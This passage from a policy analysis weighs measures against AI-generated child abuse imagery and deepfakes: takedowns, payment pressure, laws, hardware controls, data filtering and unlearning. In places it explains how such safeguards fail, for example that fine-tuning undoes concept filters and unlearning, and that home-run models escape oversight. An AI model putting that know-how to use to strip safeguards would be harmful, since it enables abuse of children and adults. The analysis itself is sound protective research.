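The interventions with the clearest results so far put pressure on companies that host models, process payments or supply computing power. They have made abuse tools harder to find, but in the best-measured case abuse didn't fall. Many open AI networks still depend on at least one such company, so similar pressure could affect them. It can't affect models that people run at home, which probably produce most AI-made CSAM.

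### Removing models from repositories

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and images of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* adds that a tool let anyone search the archive, and that a few accounts had uploaded much of the celebrity material.

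*Deepfakes on Demand*, published the month of the ban, counted over 34,000 models of identifiable people, nearly all on Civitai. If the two counts are comparable, the archive's 5,000 models are only about 15% of the original collection. Volunteers probably saved the popular models first, so the archive may cover a much larger share of past downloads. Other users moved their models to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which soon restricted celebrity content too, also under pressure from payment firms. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer fake images as a result.

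Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent. In July 2025, Transformer sent the company a list of models that broke this rule, and Hugging Face removed some but left the main uploaders' accounts open. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite multiple requests. That figure appears to come from one model that had been online for almost five months when Transformer wrote about it, so it probably overstates how long Hugging Face took to act on a complaint.

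Ollama might be a better place to intervene against uncensored language models. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub applications built on such models mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Ollama could therefore inconvenience more developers by dropping these models from its catalogue than Hugging Face could by deleting the originals. This would also inconvenience many lawful users, and determined developers could still load the files by hand. Closing the busiest copying accounts would be even less targeted. One of the top three has published 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, so banning it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one.

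### Tools that Hugging Face runs itself

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything. The company can shut down a Space, but deleting a model's weights doesn't affect the copies people already have.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, audited popular Spaces and used a language model to read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for forbidden content, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures.

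The researchers then opened their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests, or about 60% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Based on their figures, about 5% of all requests, or some 50, targeted a minor.

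This is the closest we have to a sample of what people ask an unfiltered image service to do. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. But the error message could also have raised the figure, since people who got no picture may have reworded their request and tried again. A language model did most of the classification, and nobody knows how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. Even with a large error, it would be hard to argue that abuse of these tools is rare.

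Hugging Face could require every image-editing Space to run a filter on its own servers, where visitors couldn't switch it off. Such filters sometimes block art or medical images, but they would only slightly inconvenience people who want to restore an old photograph. On 30 July 2026, a US senator wrote to the company to ask what review a Space had to pass before going public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Nobody has yet reported how strict moderation of a repository's hosted tools affects abuse.

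### Payment firms and computing suppliers

Civitai has lost both a computing supplier and a payment processor, so its history allows a rough comparison of the two.

In late 2023, OctoML generated images for Civitai's users on Amazon's servers. A 404 Media investigation found that OctoML staff thought some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes what followed. OctoML first added a filter so broad that it blocked a plain request for a nude woman, then ended the partnership. Within days, Civitai announced that it had found a potential replacement.

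Civitai changed its own rules on the day the investigation came out, before OctoML left. It began steering requests with mature themes away from depicting children, and blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. In 404 Media's tests, the celebrity filter stopped fake nudes of two well-known singers but not of some other celebrities.

Payment firms achieved more. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made images of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That same week, it banned content depicting real people, which about a year and a half of press reports had not led it to do. Civitai's announcement, *Policy Update*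 (2025), says the site had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment firms.

The rule was also blunt. It covered every depiction of a real person, including ones suitable for children, so it removed parody and ordinary portraits along with the tools for abuse. Payment firms chose it without a court or legislature deciding that the content was illegal.

Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing card payments, which suggests that pressure from card processors would be much weaker on a network paid in tokens. Users of such a network don't need a card processor, although many still need an exchange to buy tokens. A volunteer pool that charges nothing has no payments to cut off.

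### What happened when a deepfake site closed

The best test of supplier pressure is the closure of MrDeepFakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. It shut down on 5 May 2025 after a "critical service provider" permanently withdrew. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) treats the two events as a single shock and studies three other sites where people share or request such images.

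Their method is called synthetic control. For each section of a site devoted to fakes, they looked for a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections whose weekly activity had closely tracked it before the shock. If $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the fakes section in week $t$, $Y_{jt}$ the number in another section $j$, and $w_j$ that section's weight, the estimated effect is

$$\text{effect}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

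A 4chan board for adult requests received about 3,294 more posts a week than its synthetic control. The researchers read 1,000 of the board's opening posts and judged that 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. A deepfake section on another site gained about 737 posts a week. On a third site, posts labeled "AI-generated" rose by about 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change.

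To check whether these gaps were due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each unaffected section, treating it as if it had been affected. In all three cases, the gap for the section that was actually affected was the most extreme. On 4chan there were only ten sections to compare, so this result could occur by chance one time in ten.

The results are strong evidence that fakes didn't decline on these sites, but weaker evidence that the closure moved users there. Image generators improved quickly in 2025, which would have raised the number of AI-made posts but not posts of ordinary pornography, and the method can't distinguish that effect from users moving. The rise on the dedicated deepfake section began in mid-March, well before either event, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. The data end in September 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to set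 up the removal procedure the law requires, so the study tested the threat of enforcement more than enforcement itself.

### Filters inside a network

AI Horde can filter every request because one server assigns all the work. In a token-paid network, domain owners and gateway operators have only partial control because they can't stop someone from directly contacting a node that will accept the request.

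Validators may have the most influence, because their scores determine who gets paid. They could send nodes requests that any node should refuse, and lower the scores of those that comply. Someone would have to write the list of forbidden requests, and most validators would have to accept it. Tests for CSAM would need a harmless stand-in, because a node that complied with a real request would create an illegal image. No network seems to have published a trial of anything like this.

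A network could do something simpler by letting nodes refuse work without losing rewards. Suppose a node earns $R$ a month, and a filter would make it refuse a share $q$ of its requests. Let $S$ be the penalty for refusing, $p$ the monthly chance that police trace illegal output to the node, and $L$ the operator's loss if they do. An operator who cares only about money will install the filter if

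$$pL > qR + S$$

If $R$ is \$400, $q$ is 5% and the penalty is a month's suspension, the filter costs the operator \$420. Without the penalty it costs \$20, so a much smaller legal risk would persuade the operator to filter. Removing the penalty wouldn't require the network to agree on what to block. But operators could then also refuse lawful requests they dislike, including political ones, and users would have to look for another node.

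### Laws against the tools

Most countries' laws target abusive images rather than the software that makes them, but section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers programs, electronic information and services made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, so it would include a LoRA file made for that purpose. In late August 2026, the official text of the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still listed the offence as not yet in force.

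Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in Britain, and the new offence lets prosecutors bring charges over the tool alone. The government's factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, explains that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. An ordinary image model without filters would therefore probably fall outside the offence, even though people can use one to make CSAM.

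A section of the same Act titled *Purported intimate image generators* makes it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images of adults. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* doesn't list possession as part of that offence, but it does list a duty on platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that creating or requesting a fake intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime in early 2026.

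The EU has banned some AI systems since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban covers systems designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, and systems without reasonable safeguards against creating such images. The second category matters more for open networks, because it could include a general image generator that has no filter. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

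American law is patchier. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publishing images, not the tools that make them. Kamachee and colleagues quote a 2025 Arkansas law that goes further, letting the state's attorney general sue developers whose image generators lacked "reasonable safeguards" and produced deepfakes.

### Who is responsible when nobody runs the network?

The British Act offers a partial answer. If an unincorporated group commits the offence with the consent of someone who helps manage it, that person is guilty too, so a network's founders can't avoid liability just by not registering a company. British nationals can also commit the offence abroad.

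If nobody manages the network, prosecutors would have to charge individual node operators. An operator who stores an abuse model could be liable for possessing it, and one who answers requests with it could be liable for supplying it as a service. Both have a defence if they can prove they didn't know what the model was and had no reason to suspect it.

The Act also protects internet services that only pass on traffic, or that store users' files without knowing what they are and remove them promptly once they find out. This protection seems to fit a Tor relay fairly well. It fits a node that runs the model much less well, because the node does the computing that produces the image. A volunteer who holds one slice of a split model is a harder case, because the slice can't make an image alone but the offence extends to things adapted for "facilitating" the creation of one. Courts haven't considered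 any of these questions.

Possession offences are the only measure discussed here that directly covers a private copy at home, but police will usually find the copy only after they have another reason to search the computer.

### Computing hardware

Large models need expensive machines, so governments could ask the firms that rent out these machines to check who their customers are, as banks do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that governments could intervene this way even after a developer has published a model's weights, because most people can't afford to run large models at scale.

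Kryś and colleagues worry that true peer-to-peer networks could leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", because the machines coordinate with each other, check each other's work and replace members that drop out. When they wrote, no training network had become fully decentralised, although several companies were aiming for it. They expect hardware to keep mattering, partly because the fast memory that large models need is so expensive. They also see benefits in decentralisation, which could spread access to AI and limit the power of a few companies.

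*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines tools for governing models while they run. Existing rules mostly apply to training. The EU, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, regardless of how much computing people later use to run it. The paper lists twenty ways to monitor use, verify what a provider is running, or enforce limits, and rates how ready each one is. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production.

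Ansari's ratings are weak evidence about open AI networks because they draw on four commercial vendors and exclude home computers and independently run open-weight models. They also assume that the provider cooperates. No tool was adequate against a state that runs its own models, and fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on an outside platform can survive. An anonymous node operator is much weaker than a state but has just as little reason to cooperate. The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

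Hardware controls could make it harder to rent enough GPUs for a strong hacking model or for advanced help with biological weapons, but they would do almost nothing about sexual imagery, because image models run on a single gaming card. Lawful customers would also lose some privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run.

### Safeguards built into the weights

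A developer can make an open-weight model safer for everyone only before releasing it. One approach is to leave harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Stable Diffusion provides a natural experiment in filtering training data. Stability AI trained the 1.x versions on largely unfiltered web images and the 2.x versions on data with most of the pornography removed. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 models with sexual-content tags on Civitai that were based on 1.x, and only 186 based on 2.x.

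The 200-fold difference exaggerates what the filter did to the model itself. Going by the paper's ratios, there were also about 76,000 non-sexual models based on 1.x and about 930 based on 2.x. People mostly avoided version 2.x, and sexual models made up about a sixth of those based on it, down from about a third for 1.x. Forum users complained that 2.x was bad at celebrities and artists' styles as well as nudity. Many of those who wanted sexual images kept using the older version. Stability AI later released SDXL, apparently with less strict filtering, and Civitai hosts 19,015 sexual models based on it.

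In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a different filter, which removes pictures of children from training data so that a model can't combine them with adult content. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the stand-in after a few more attempts, and further training undid the protection entirely, even when the filter had removed every picture of a child. They conclude that current filters give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none.

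The filter also harmed lawful uses. The models became worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

Creţu and colleagues tested what a person can do with some effort, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what people on one site did. Both can be right if most people don't make that effort. Kamachee and colleagues rely on this when they reject the argument that safeguards are pointless once unfiltered models exist. They note that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little skill, and cite research on piracy in which removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The piracy comparison is weaker for CSAM, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while offenders have no legal substitute and organised offenders share instructions.

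Another approach is to train a model to forget what it learned. Most such methods fail against clever prompts or a little further training, but newer ones last longer. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images while the model could still learn from harmless ones. That would stop a casual user, but it might not stop someone with a gaming graphics card and a weekend to spend on retraining, who could then upload the result for everyone else.

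Developers rarely report trying these interventions. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video models and found no developer that reported testing its model against harmful fine-tuning. Alibaba reported filtering the training data for its Wan models, but those models accounted for 62% of the sexual video models the researchers found on Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41% of the non-sexual ones.

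### Methods borrowed from anonymity networks

Some methods that police have used on Tor might work better on AI services. When the FBI ran Playpen, it had to distribute abuse images to identify users. A decoy AI service needs no illegal material because it can record the prompt and return an error, as Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment demonstrates. Police could run such a chatbot at an onion address or join a network as an ordinary node. They would still need a way to identify the sender and would also collect lawful users' prompts.

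Publicising such an operation might scare people away from shared hosts, as the Hansa takeover seems to have frightened some vendors. That would be a real obstacle for hackers who need a data-centre model. But people who make sexual images could switch to running a model at home, where they are harder to catch.

The table sorts these measures by where anyone has tested them. "Tested on AI" includes tests that measured only part of the effect.

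| Measure | Where tested | Result | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing models from a repository | AI | Over 5,000 banned models reappeared; effect on abuse unknown | Loss of parody and fan art |
| Payment pressure | AI | Civitai banned real people; effect on abuse unknown | High, since the ban covered harmless images |
| Supplier withdrawal | AI | Civitai found a possible replacement in days; MrDeepFakes closed, but fakes elsewhere didn't fall | A filter blocked lawful nudity |
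| Laws against publishing fakes | AI | No early fall on three sites; removal duty came later | Low if removal requests are honest |
| Filtering training data | AI | Fewer sexual models, but users kept older versions | Worse at some ordinary subjects |
| Training a model to forget | AI, in laboratories | Newest methods resist limited retraining | Probably small |
| One filter for a whole volunteer pool | AI | AI Horde's founder tested it; no independent measurement | Some harmless images blocked |
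| Dropping sites from search | Anonymity networks only | New decoy forums lost nearly all visitors | Occasional wrong removals |
| Police running the service | Anonymity networks only | Identified users; some vendors changed names | Police see lawful users' activity |
| Tracing cryptocurrency payments | Anonymity networks only | Hundreds of arrests | Less financial privacy |
| Strict moderation of hosted tools | Untested | Unknown | Small for photo editing |
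| Validators enforcing content rules | Untested | Unknown | Depends on who writes the rules |
| Letting nodes refuse work without penalty | Untested | Unknown | Operators may refuse lawful requests |
| Offences for possessing abuse tools | Untested | Unknown | Low if limited to purpose-built tools |
| Identity checks for renting GPUs | Untested | Unknown | Less privacy for every customer |
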